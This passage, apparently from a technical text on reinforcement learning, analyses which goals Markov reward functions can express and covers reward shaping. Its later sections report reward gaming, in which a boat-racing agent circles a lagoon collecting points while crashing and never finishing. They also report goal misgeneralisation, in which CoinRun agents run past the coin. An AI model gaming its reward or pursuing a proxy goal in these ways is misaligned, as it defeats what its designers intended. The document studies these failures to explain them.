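- an ordering of *trajectories*, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. For example, Alice may want Bob to reach the goal safely within 30 steps, or at least a subgoal within 20.

The analysis covers only deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state, and compares them by their value from the starting state. A reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if all the policies in the set have the same value and every other policy has a lower value. For each form of task, there is some task in some environment that no Markov reward function expresses.

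### Two rooms

Their main example has two states and two actions. It could describe a cleaning robot that switches between two rooms at every step, whichever action it takes. In each room it can sweep (action 1) or mop (action 2). The designer wants it to sweep one room and mop the other, but doesn't mind which room it sweeps.

Write V12 for the value of sweeping the first room and mopping the second, and so on. The robot is in the first room at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, so with γ = 0.9 the reward for its action there counts 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26 times in total. The reward for its action in the second room counts 0.9/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.74 times. For example,

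V12 = 5.26 × R(first, sweep) + 4.74 × R(second, mop)

The four values contain only four such terms, one for each room and action. V12 and V21 together contain each term once, and so do V11 and V22. Therefore

V12 + V21 = V11 + V22

Suppose both wanted policies are optimal, with value M. Then V11 and V22 add up to 2M, and since neither can exceed M, both equal M. Any reward function that makes the two wanted policies optimal therefore also makes sweeping both rooms and mopping both rooms optimal. The same argument works for two-step trajectories.

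A looser criterion lets the acceptable policies have different values, as long as each is higher than the value of every unacceptable one. No reward function meets this criterion here, because if V12 and V21 were both higher than V11 and V22, then V12 + V21 couldn't equal V11 + V22. Some other sets meet only the looser criterion. If mopping both rooms is the only unacceptable policy, a reward of 1 for sweeping and 0 for mopping gives the acceptable policies values of 10, 5.26 and 4.74, and the unacceptable one 0. But no reward function gives the three acceptable policies the same value without giving it to the fourth as well.

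As with the coffee run, adding memory to the state solves the problem. If the state records the robot's last action, a reward function can express the task by giving −1 for repeating that action and 0 otherwise.

Abel and colleagues also give a less interesting example, in which Alice wants the agent to take action 1 in the second state, but the agent never reaches that state. A policy that would take action 2 there therefore has the same value. Bowling and colleagues exclude such tasks because the two policies produce identical histories. This seems right, since Alice would never see a difference between them.

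### Menus of actions

Skalse and Abate show that a reward function can make exactly the policies in a given set optimal from every state if and only if the set consists of all policies that choose from a fixed list of permitted actions in each state. Each list must contain at least one action. A reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others then makes exactly these policies optimal. The condition is necessary because each action in a given state has the same value under every optimal policy, so an agent can follow one optimal policy in some states and another elsewhere without losing reward.

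In the two-room example, the menu for each room can be sweep, mop, or either. These menus give nine of the 15 non-empty sets that the four policies can form. The other six are the pairs "different actions" and "same action", and the four sets of three policies.

For the same reason, no Markov reward function can single out the policies that satisfy "always move in the same direction". In a grid, these policies are always north, always south, always east and always west. If all four are optimal from every square, then every direction is optimal in every square, and a robot that zigzags does just as well. Markov rewards also can't make randomising the only optimal choice. In rock, paper, scissors, a player may want to choose each option a third of the time, but if that policy is optimal, so is always playing rock.

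However, a menu with one action for each state can specify any single deterministic policy, so the reward hypothesis is trivially true of goals that accept only one such policy.

### Finding a reward function or ruling one out

Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function for a known environment, or establishes that there is none. For each relevant policy, the algorithm computes the same list of expected discounted visits to state-action pairs as in the proof about weighted sums. It then treats the rewards as unknowns in a *linear program*, a problem in which one maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. It imposes two kinds of constraint:

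1. All acceptable policies have the same value.
2. Every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state has a value lower by at least ε.

The program maximises ε. If the maximum is above 0, the rewards it finds express the task, and if not, no Markov reward does. The rewards need upper and lower limits, since otherwise doubling them all would double ε.

In the two rooms, the second constraint requires V11 + ε ≤ V12 and V22 + ε ≤ V21. Adding these gives V11 + V22 + 2ε ≤ V12 + V21. Since V11 + V22 = V12 + V21, ε can't be positive.

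Checking only the neighbours of acceptable policies takes much less work than checking every policy. On the six-square floor, each policy has 16 neighbours among the 624 other policies. Checking the neighbours is enough because a planner can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing one state's action at a time, without ever lowering the value. If the planner starts from an unacceptable policy, the constraints ensure that the optimal policy it reaches is acceptable, so it must pass through a neighbour of the acceptable set. That neighbour is at least as good as the starting policy and worse than every acceptable policy, so the starting policy is also worse than every acceptable policy.

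Similar programs handle orderings of policies and trajectories. The running time is polynomial in the size of the input, but the input includes the designer's list of policies or comparisons, whose length can grow exponentially with the number of states. The algorithm also requires that rewards can be any real numbers. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, deciding whether some reward function satisfies a list of comparisons is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method.

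### One task in several environments

If the robot may have to work in any of several known environments, the designer can put the constraints for all of them into one program. Abel and colleagues prove that this program sometimes has no solution, so no single reward function expresses the task in all the environments, even if the task is expressible in each one separately.

In their example, a robot starts in the left or right room of a building with equal probability. The task is to take action 1 in the left room and action 2 in the right one. In the first building, action 1 means staying put and action 2 means changing rooms, so the correct policy brings the robot to the left room and keeps it there. A reward of 1 for the left room and −1 for the right one expresses this. In the second building, the two actions have the opposite effects, so the correct policy brings the robot to the right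 room and keeps it there, which requires the opposite rewards.

The proof covers only rewards that depend on the state. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards on actions, but a reward on actions can express this task. Because the task is a menu, a reward of 0 for the wanted action in each room and −1 for the other works in both buildings. Difficulties are more likely when the goal is an outcome and the right actions depend on the transition probabilities, as with the jammed door.

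### How common are inexpressible sets?

Abel and colleagues estimated this in small random environments, usually with four states, three actions and γ = 0.95. In each setting, they tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies with the linear program. They varied the number of states and actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the size of the sets and how much the policies in each set differed.

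In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express some of the sets but not all. The proportion they could express fell as the sets grew, and fell most strikingly as the policies in a set became more different from one another. Markov rewards could express clearly more sets when acceptable policies were allowed to have unequal values. Abel and colleagues warn that these trends may depend on their choice of environments.

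Under the menu rule, if the agent can reach every state, a set of two policies is expressible only if they differ in a single state. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, and each differs from eight others in a single state, so two different policies chosen at random have a 10% chance of being expressible. But designers don't choose acceptable policies at random, so the experiment gives little idea of how often they would meet this problem in practice.

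A second experiment tested whether an agent can learn from a reward function that the linear program produces. It used the well-known grid with a goal and a fire, with a 35% chance that a move would slip sideways. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, the agent had to move at right angles to the direct route until a slip carried it forward. Abel and colleagues trained Q-learning agents with either the program's rewards or the usual +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, in 50 runs of 250 episodes each.

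With the program's rewards, the agent quickly learned one of the two acceptable policies. With the usual rewards, its policy remained slightly different from both. This doesn't make the program's rewards better in general, because the experiment measured how close the agent came to the same policies that the program had used to produce the rewards. The designer also had to know those policies and the transition probabilities beforehand. Abel and colleagues say that the two reward functions convey different objectives.

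### Attitudes to risk

Some tasks are hard to express because the designer cares about more than the average result. A cautious designer may prefer a policy that always earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, although the second earns 5.5 on average. Economists model this preference with a concave utility function, such as the square root, which gives the first policy a score of 2.24 and the second an average score of 1.66.

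Skalse and Abate prove that, if γ is at least 0.5, a designer cannot build this caution into a new Markov reward by making the new discounted total a concave function of the old one. If two reward functions with the same γ put all trajectories in the same order, one total is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. An agent that maximises the average total therefore treats gambles the same way under both.

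Suppose a robot earns 1 for each parcel it delivers, and the designer wants a new reward function whose discounted total is the square root of the old total. A run with no deliveries must still total 0, so a step without a delivery earns 0. A run with one delivery, at step 0, must total 1, so a delivery earns 1. If the only delivery is at step 1 instead, the old total is 0.9 at γ = 0.9, and the new total should be √0.9 ≈ 0.95. But the delivery still earns 1, which is discounted to 0.9.

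This theorem keeps the discount factor γ fixed, so it is consistent with the earlier finding that changing γ changes an agent's attitude to uncertain arrival times.

The theorem covers all sequences of states and actions, including those that can't occur in a given environment. If there is only one way to reach each state, as in a tree, the state already determines the whole history. The final reward can then be any function of the total so far. Skalse and Abate give little weight to this exception, because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward function would not transfer to another environment. A planner can create the same conditions by adding the running total to the state, as GUBS does with cost, but this makes the state space much larger.

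### What the agent could have done

Another kind of instruction is about what the agent is able to do. For example, "You should always be able to return to the start" requires the robot to keep a route back available, but not to take it. Skalse and Abate call such tasks *modal*, and define a modal reward as one that may depend on the transition probabilities as well as on the state and action.

In any single environment, an ordinary reward function can replace a modal one. On the six-square floor, the designer can see that the robot cannot get back from the stairwell and penalise it for being there. The robot cannot get back from the dock either, but only because the designer made the dock absorbing to write asap(p). A designer who wants both asap(p) and the modal goal would have to write asap(p) another way.

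If somebody locks a door, the agent may no longer be able to return from some squares, so the rewards for those squares must change. Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward function ranks policies as a modal reward does in every environment, unless the modal reward's ranking doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions. They also argue that, in practice, the designer would have to list every state from which the agent can return, whereas a learning agent is meant to work in environments nobody has mapped.

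Modal instructions can also be more robust. Suppose a robot trains in a simulation that makes some dangers look less likely than they are. Instructing it to avoid states from which it could quickly get into danger, rather than only the dangerous states themselves, leaves a margin for this error.

Skalse and Abate sketch a learning method for such tasks but don't test it. The agent learns a second value function, V, for returning to the start, using a reward of 1 there and a γ very close to 1. It then multiplies the reward for its main task by tanh(V), which is 0 if there is no way back and approaches 1 as V grows. This works only if the task rewards are never negative. With the step penalty of asap(p), a robot in the stairwell would get 0 per step instead of −1, which would give it a reason to fall.

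### Several rewards with minimum totals

Multiple rewards can express the two-room task without memory. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) sets a minimum total for each reward and accepts a policy if it reaches all the minimums. In the two-room task, mopping earns 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, while sweeping earns 0 on both. The first total must be at least 2 and the second at least −8. The table gives the totals for γ = 0.9, with a randomised policy added in the last row.

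| Policy | First total | Second total | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep both rooms | 0 | 0 | no |
| Sweep the first, mop the second | 4.74 | −4.74 | yes |
| Mop the first, sweep the second | 5.26 | −5.26 | yes |
| Mop both rooms | 10 | −10 | no |
| Toss a coin at every step | 5 | −5 | yes |

In effect, the first minimum requires enough mopping and the second forbids too much. Miura proves that this approach can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the unacceptable ones, as long as no acceptable policy behaves exactly like an unacceptable one. It needs at most one reward per unacceptable policy, and one reward can often exclude several.

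The proof uses the same lists of visits as the linear program. No deterministic policy's list is an average of other policies' lists, so for each unacceptable policy there is a reward and a minimum that exclude it without excluding any acceptable policy. A single reward and minimum cannot separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones if some average of the acceptable lists equals some average of the unacceptable lists. This happens in the two rooms, where the two wanted lists have the same average as the two unwanted ones.

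The last row of the table shows a limit of the method. A robot that tosses a coin at every step often does the same thing in both rooms, but its list of visits is exactly the average of the two wanted lists, so any rewards and minimums that accept both wanted policies must accept this one too. The guarantee for deterministic policies is therefore of limited use with learning methods that randomise.

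### Goals that break the axioms

Bowling and colleagues ask instead which preferences a reward function can represent. Any goal that no Markov reward can represent must break at least one of their five conditions (introduced in the background section) or one of the assumptions behind them.

*Completeness* requires a judgement on every pair of options, even if the judgement is that they are equally good. Suppose a designer can't say whether it is better for a care robot to respect a patient's privacy or to call for help sooner. If the designer judged these equally good, making the call one second earlier would lead them to prefer calling. But they may remain just as unsure, in which case they had not judged the options equally good.

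*Transitivity* rules out circular preferences, which a reasonable-looking rule can produce. Suppose a designer compares routes two at a time and prefers the one that is better on at least two of three criteria. From best to worst, the routes rank A, B, C for speed, B, C, A for energy use and C, A, B for noise. The designer then prefers A to B for speed and noise, B to C for speed and energy use, and C to A for energy use and noise. No reward function can match these preferences, because A's value would have to exceed B's, B's would have to exceed C's, and C's would have to exceed A's.

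*Independence* fails if the designer penalises variability. Suppose a policy's score is its mean total minus four times the variance. A guaranteed total of 2 scores 2, and a guaranteed total of 1 scores 1, so the first is preferred. If each option is changed to give its original total with 50% probability and a total of 0 otherwise, the first has mean 1 and variance 1, so it scores −3. The second has mean 0.5 and variance 0.25, so it scores −0.5. Mixing the same chance of a zero total into both options has reversed the preference.

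In a related example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1. With the penalty above, its best policy is to choose the opposite of what it received. The total is then always 1, which gives a score of 1, while always choosing 1 gives a score of 0.5. The best policy depends on the earlier reward, so no Markov reward makes it optimal unless the state records that reward. Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to their fifth condition and propose enlarging the state. A larger state can make the right policy optimal, but it doesn't restore independence, so no reward function would rank all the policies by this score.

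*Continuity* requires that, for any three ranked outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Strict priority rules out such a gamble, as with the hospital robot's blood sample and post. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, accepting the reward hypothesis means denying that values can be incommensurable or incomparable.

*Temporal γ-indifference* concerns the strength of preferences, which Bowling and colleagues define using gambles. A is preferred to B as strongly as C is to D if an even chance of A or D is as good as an even chance of B or C. Since γ(t) lies between 0 and 1, adding a step t before both A and B can weaken or cancel the preference between them, but can't reverse it.

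The two-room task violates this condition. Let A be "mop the second room" and B be "sweep the second room". The designer prefers A if the robot has just swept the first room, and B if it has just mopped it. If the designer already prefers A or B without a first step, one of these first steps reverses that preference. If the designer has no preference without a first step, either first step creates one, which the condition also rules out.

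One objection to all such axioms is that people often violate them, as Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others found in experiments. Bowling and colleagues reply that how people behave in pursuit of a goal is separate from the goal itself. This reply is less convincing when the designer derives the reward from people's choices between pairs of runs, because those choices are then the only evidence about the goal, and they may be inconsistent.

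Skalse and Abate find the five axioms difficult to use in practice and offer their own results as more direct tests. A designer with a cautious or modal task can look up the relevant theorem instead of searching for a pair of gambles that violates one of the axioms.

### Rewards as a notation for preferences

The most recent account, by Abel and Ho, treats rewards as a language in which the numbers are the syntax and the preferences over policies that they produce are the meaning. On this view, the two-room example is a meaning that Markov rewards cannot express.

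Under the 2021 theorem, some environments have sets of acceptable policies that no Markov reward expresses. Abel and Ho informally restate this as a claim about every finite environment, which is too strong. In an environment with one state, every set of deterministic policies is a menu of allowed actions, so Markov rewards can express them all.

The comparison with language also highlights how goals combine. In one of their examples, a rat wants a large cheese and a small blue one, and on another occasion it wants the large cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two routes would take it straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals first and then plan a new route.

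Abel and Ho compare a dozen or so goal languages by what they can express and how easy they are to compute with. Markov rewards suit dynamic programming methods such as policy iteration. Lexicographic goals can express preferences that Markov rewards can't, but don't support these methods. Abel and Ho also list average reward as more expressive than Markov reward. This is doubtful as a general claim because a long-run average, unlike an ordinary discounted reward, ignores any finite delay.

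## When the agent satisfies the reward and misses the goal

Many goals have a suitable Markov reward function, including ordinary achievement goals such as finishing a boat race or picking up a coin. Researchers trained agents on these two tasks, and the agents still missed the goal. The boat race reward was for something other than finishing, while the coin game reward was right but the agents learned to pursue something else.

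### The boat that went in circles

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Most people think the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI used the score as the reward and assumed it would reflect how well the agent raced.

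The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared some time after being hit. It drove in a large circle, timed to hit each target just as it reappeared. The agent repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

By the rule of An and colleagues for goal rewards, finishing would have to be worth more than the loop to prevent this. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the loop pays 1 every ten steps, starting at step 10, and γ = 0.99. Its value is

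γ^10 + γ^20 + γ^30 + … = γ^10/(1 − γ^10) ≈ 9.46

If the finish is 50 steps away and reaching it ends the race with a reward of F, going straight there is worth 0.99^50 × F ≈ 0.605F. The agent therefore finishes only if F is more than 15.6. Changing the discount factor doesn't help much.

| γ | Value of the loop | Finishing reward must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 103.9 |
| 0.978 | 4.0 | 12.2 |
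| 0.99 | 9.46 | 15.6 |
| 0.999 | 99.5 | 104.6 |

The threshold for the finishing reward is never below about 12.2, whatever the value of γ, because a low γ discounts the distant finish too heavily and a high γ makes the loop worth too much. Without discounting or a time limit, the loop's total reward is infinite, so no finishing reward is large enough.

The designer could add memory to the state and reward each target only once, but the boat would still get no reward for crossing the finish line after the last target. The step penalty of asap(p) expresses the goal of the race much better, though designers are often tempted to reward progress as well so that the agent learns faster.

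### Guidance that loops cannot exploit

Adding rewards to make a task easier to learn is called *reward shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of it that leaves the optimal policies alone. The designer chooses a *potential*, Φ, which gives each state a number, such as an estimate of how close it is to the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

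F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a loop passes through three squares with potentials 0, 5 and 10, and γ = 0.99. The moves from 0 to 5 and from 5 to 10 earn rewards of 4.95 and 4.9, and the move back to the first square earns −10. Discounted to the start of the loop, the total is 4.95 + 0.99 × 4.9 − 0.9801 × 10 = 0. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that single steps of a loop may earn a positive reward, but no policy gains by looping.

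The reason is that the sum telescopes. Over a run of N steps, the potential of every state in between enters once with a plus and once with a minus, and the two cancel. What remains is

γ^N × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the run never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. Every policy's value then changes by the same amount, −Φ(first state), so shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, not just which ones are optimal. In the boat race, the designer could use the distance covered along the course as the potential and give a reward for finishing. Circling in the lagoon would gain the boat nothing, so any positive finishing reward would be enough to make finishing better than circling.

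A potential doesn't need to be tuned to the transition probabilities, unlike the size of a penalty or a goal reward. A badly chosen potential may slow learning, but it doesn't change the goal. Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive number, may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

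For asap(p), a natural potential is minus the estimated number of steps to the goal. In the 20-square corridor, one action moves the robot forward and the other sends it back to the start. With this potential, γ = 1 and the usual step penalty, each forward move earns −1 + 1 = 0, while going back from a square with five moves left earns −1 − 20 + 5 = −16. A Q-learner with initial estimates of 0 therefore tries "back" at most once on each square. Shaping affects a Q-learner in the same way as starting its estimates at the potential instead of at 0, which is another case of the link Koenig found between rewards and initial estimates.

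DeepMind (2020) attributes the boat's behaviour to a shaping reward that was not potential-based. This is only partly convincing, because OpenAI does not mention a reward for finishing that the points were added to. If the points were the only reward, replacing them with potential differences would have given every policy the same value. Shaping can guide an agent towards a goal only if some other reward expresses that goal.

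### Why the potential must end at zero

The argument about endless runs fails when training runs stop at the goal, because the term γ^N × Φ(last state) then remains and depends on where the agent ends up. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, the shaped rewards for reaching them are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent chooses the final state with a reward of 0 whenever γ is above about 0.1.

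If the agent instead stayed in the first final state for ever, it would receive γ × 1,000 − 1,000 at each further step. Discounted to the moment of arrival, these small losses add up to −1,000 and cancel the bonus exactly. If the episode ends on arrival, the agent keeps the bonus, much as a pole-balancing agent can escape future penalties by letting the pole fall.

Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last move. That only shifts the problem back one step, since the states just before the two endings may also have unequal potentials. Setting the potential to 0 in whatever state a run stops fixes the problem. This includes runs that stop at a time limit, but the same state can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it.

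Some methods break this rule on purpose. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) leaves the final potentials non-zero and relies on the rest of its procedure to recover an optimal policy. Many newer methods also change the shaping reward during training, for instance as the agent's value estimates improve. The 1999 guarantee is for a fixed potential, and Bahrpeyma treats the relation between the speed of these changes and the learner's stability as unresolved.

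### The agents that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun without shaping in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In this platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and nothing else gives any reward. With their discount factor of 0.999, this is the goal-reward version of asap("at the coin"), and it contains no loop to exploit.

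Agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They were then tested on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still dealt competently with the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

The reward did not favour running to the end without the coin, which is worth 0, whereas reaching a coin 100 steps from the start is worth 10 × 0.999^100 ≈ 9.05. Unlike the boat, which scored very well on a reward that did not match the goal, these agents scored badly on a reward that matched it. Langosco and colleagues call the agents' failure *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but appears to use them for a different goal.

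They make this definition precise by asking whether a run looks more like the pursuit of some goal or a fixed set of reactions to what is nearby. On a 20 by 20 grid, runs to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a policy that lost its way from a new starting point. The calculation needs a list of possible goals and quickly becomes too large, so it is hard to apply to agents like those in the coin game.

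The exact goal the agents had learned is also hard to identify. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to see whether the agent was heading for the wall or just heading right. It went through the wall all 114 times it got there. Their training method uses two networks, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates how much reward will follow. In a typical run, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and in a test on 950 images, a visible coin made no discernible difference to the estimate. The actor had thus learned from the critic but did not pursue what the critic rated highly. The coin still had some effect on the agents' behaviour, since they missed it somewhat less often than a policy would if the coin were invisible.

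### Rewards for planning and rewards for training

If the designer had replaced the reward for the coin with a reward of 10 for reaching the place beside the right-hand wall, the agent would have received the same reward at the same step in every training level. With the same random numbers, training would have produced an identical agent. The agent therefore could not have learned from training which of the two reward functions the designer had in mind.

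A planner like that of Dean and colleagues doesn't have this problem, because it receives the transition probabilities and the reward function itself, which defines what is optimal in every state of the model. If someone moves the coin, the planner computes a new policy that leads to the coin. In training, the reward makes some learned behaviours more likely than others, but only through the states the agent visits. How the agent behaves elsewhere depends on how its network generalises. A Q-learner with a separate table entry for each state would not pursue any goal in a new level, because its estimates there would still be at their initial values.

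The theorems about which goals a reward function can express concern optimal policies and policy orders. They apply directly to a planner with a correct model and to a learner that has explored everything thoroughly. They don't establish what a trained agent will pursue in situations it never met in training.

More varied training helps a lot in the coin game. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by another group, replicates the original failure and finds that training with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for agents to find them anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) instead has the agent keep learning in the changed levels without rewards, and reports that the agent pursued the coin correctly.

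To know what to vary, the designer has to guess which features the agent might confuse with the goal. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze with a reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line. When they then gave the agents a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agents went for the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designer cared about the shape or the colour, because the training reward did not distinguish between them.

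In another maze, agents received a reward for each chest they opened, and opening a chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, because they had learned to treat collecting keys as a goal rather than a step towards opening chests. Half the keys were useless, and the detour reduced the agents' discounted reward.

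### How experts write rewards

Two studies by overlapping groups of researchers looked at how people who know the field write rewards. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 24 practitioners about their most recent reward function, and 92% said they had arrived at it by trial and error. They then watched 30 others, from advanced undergraduates to a postdoctoral researcher, write a reward function.

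The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gets thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The goal is for the agent to be not hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 when not hungry and 0 otherwise expresses the goal exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of participants still added some form of shaping.

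Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each submitted reward. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards led to the right behaviour. Only 47% did so in every layout, including those with food and water in opposite corners. One participant chose these numbers:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −1 | 0.3 |
| **Not hungry** | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever. The agent earns 0.3 for each step without thirst, while a trip to the food risks a long walk back at −1 per step. This happens even though the table ranks the four conditions reasonably, since an agent that isn't thirsty can at least eat. As with the boat, a small reward that the agent can collect at every step outweighs the goal.

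Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by rating how good each condition was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. A potential is a rating of states. If the participants had kept the plain reward for not being hungry and used their ratings as the potential Φ, with Φ set to 0 at the end of the 200 steps, no choice of ratings could have changed the best policy.

Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants (68%) "overfit" their rewards, meaning that they had tried and dropped a reward function that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion was easy to meet, since one such result was enough and "clearly better" meant 20,000 more steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, or four more steps per 200-step episode. But some differences were much larger. With one algorithm, a participant's discarded reward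 function gave about 28 steps without hunger per episode, compared with 0.2 for the submitted one.

In a separate experiment, they ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well a Q-learner performed the task with each. The ranking at a discount factor of γ = 0.99 had almost no correlation with the ranking at γ = 0.8 (0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1). This may be partly because some of the functions have different optimal policies at different discount factors. A designer who has tested a reward at one γ can't assume it will work at another.

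### Rewards for automated driving

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. At least 13 used shaping, such as rewards for staying near the middle of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. They examined ten publications in detail, usually by writing to the researchers. Eight of the ten used shaping, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the reward for the task or discussed whether it preserved the optimal policy. Eight research teams described how they had designed their rewards, and all of them had used trial and error.

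For nine of the ten reward functions, Knox and colleagues could work out the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and for one that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher total.

They then calculated how many crashes each reward function would tolerate, using the kind of gamble that appears in the continuity axiom. Let p be the proportion of trips that must succeed for driving to score the same as staying parked:

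total(parked) = p × total(success) + (1 − p) × total(crash)

Suppose a successful 10-kilometre trip is worth 100, staying parked 0 and a crash halfway −400. Then p is 0.8, which means four successful trips for each crash, or one crash every 45 kilometres. To require a million kilometres per crash, the designer would have to set the penalty at about 10 million.

By a rough estimate from US figures, none of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that of a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Under the strictest, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as such a driver would still score as well as a parked one. The comparison is imperfect because one of the nine was for a racing video game, where a crash matters less, and the human figures count only collisions reported to the police. Knox and colleagues also left out discounting, although nearly all the publications used it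 in training. But these weaknesses are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

Knox and colleagues accept that a large crash penalty can stop a beginner from learning to drive, because a car that still crashes often does best by not moving. They suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. The small penalty then serves as temporary shaping, and the reward used at the end of training expresses the goal.
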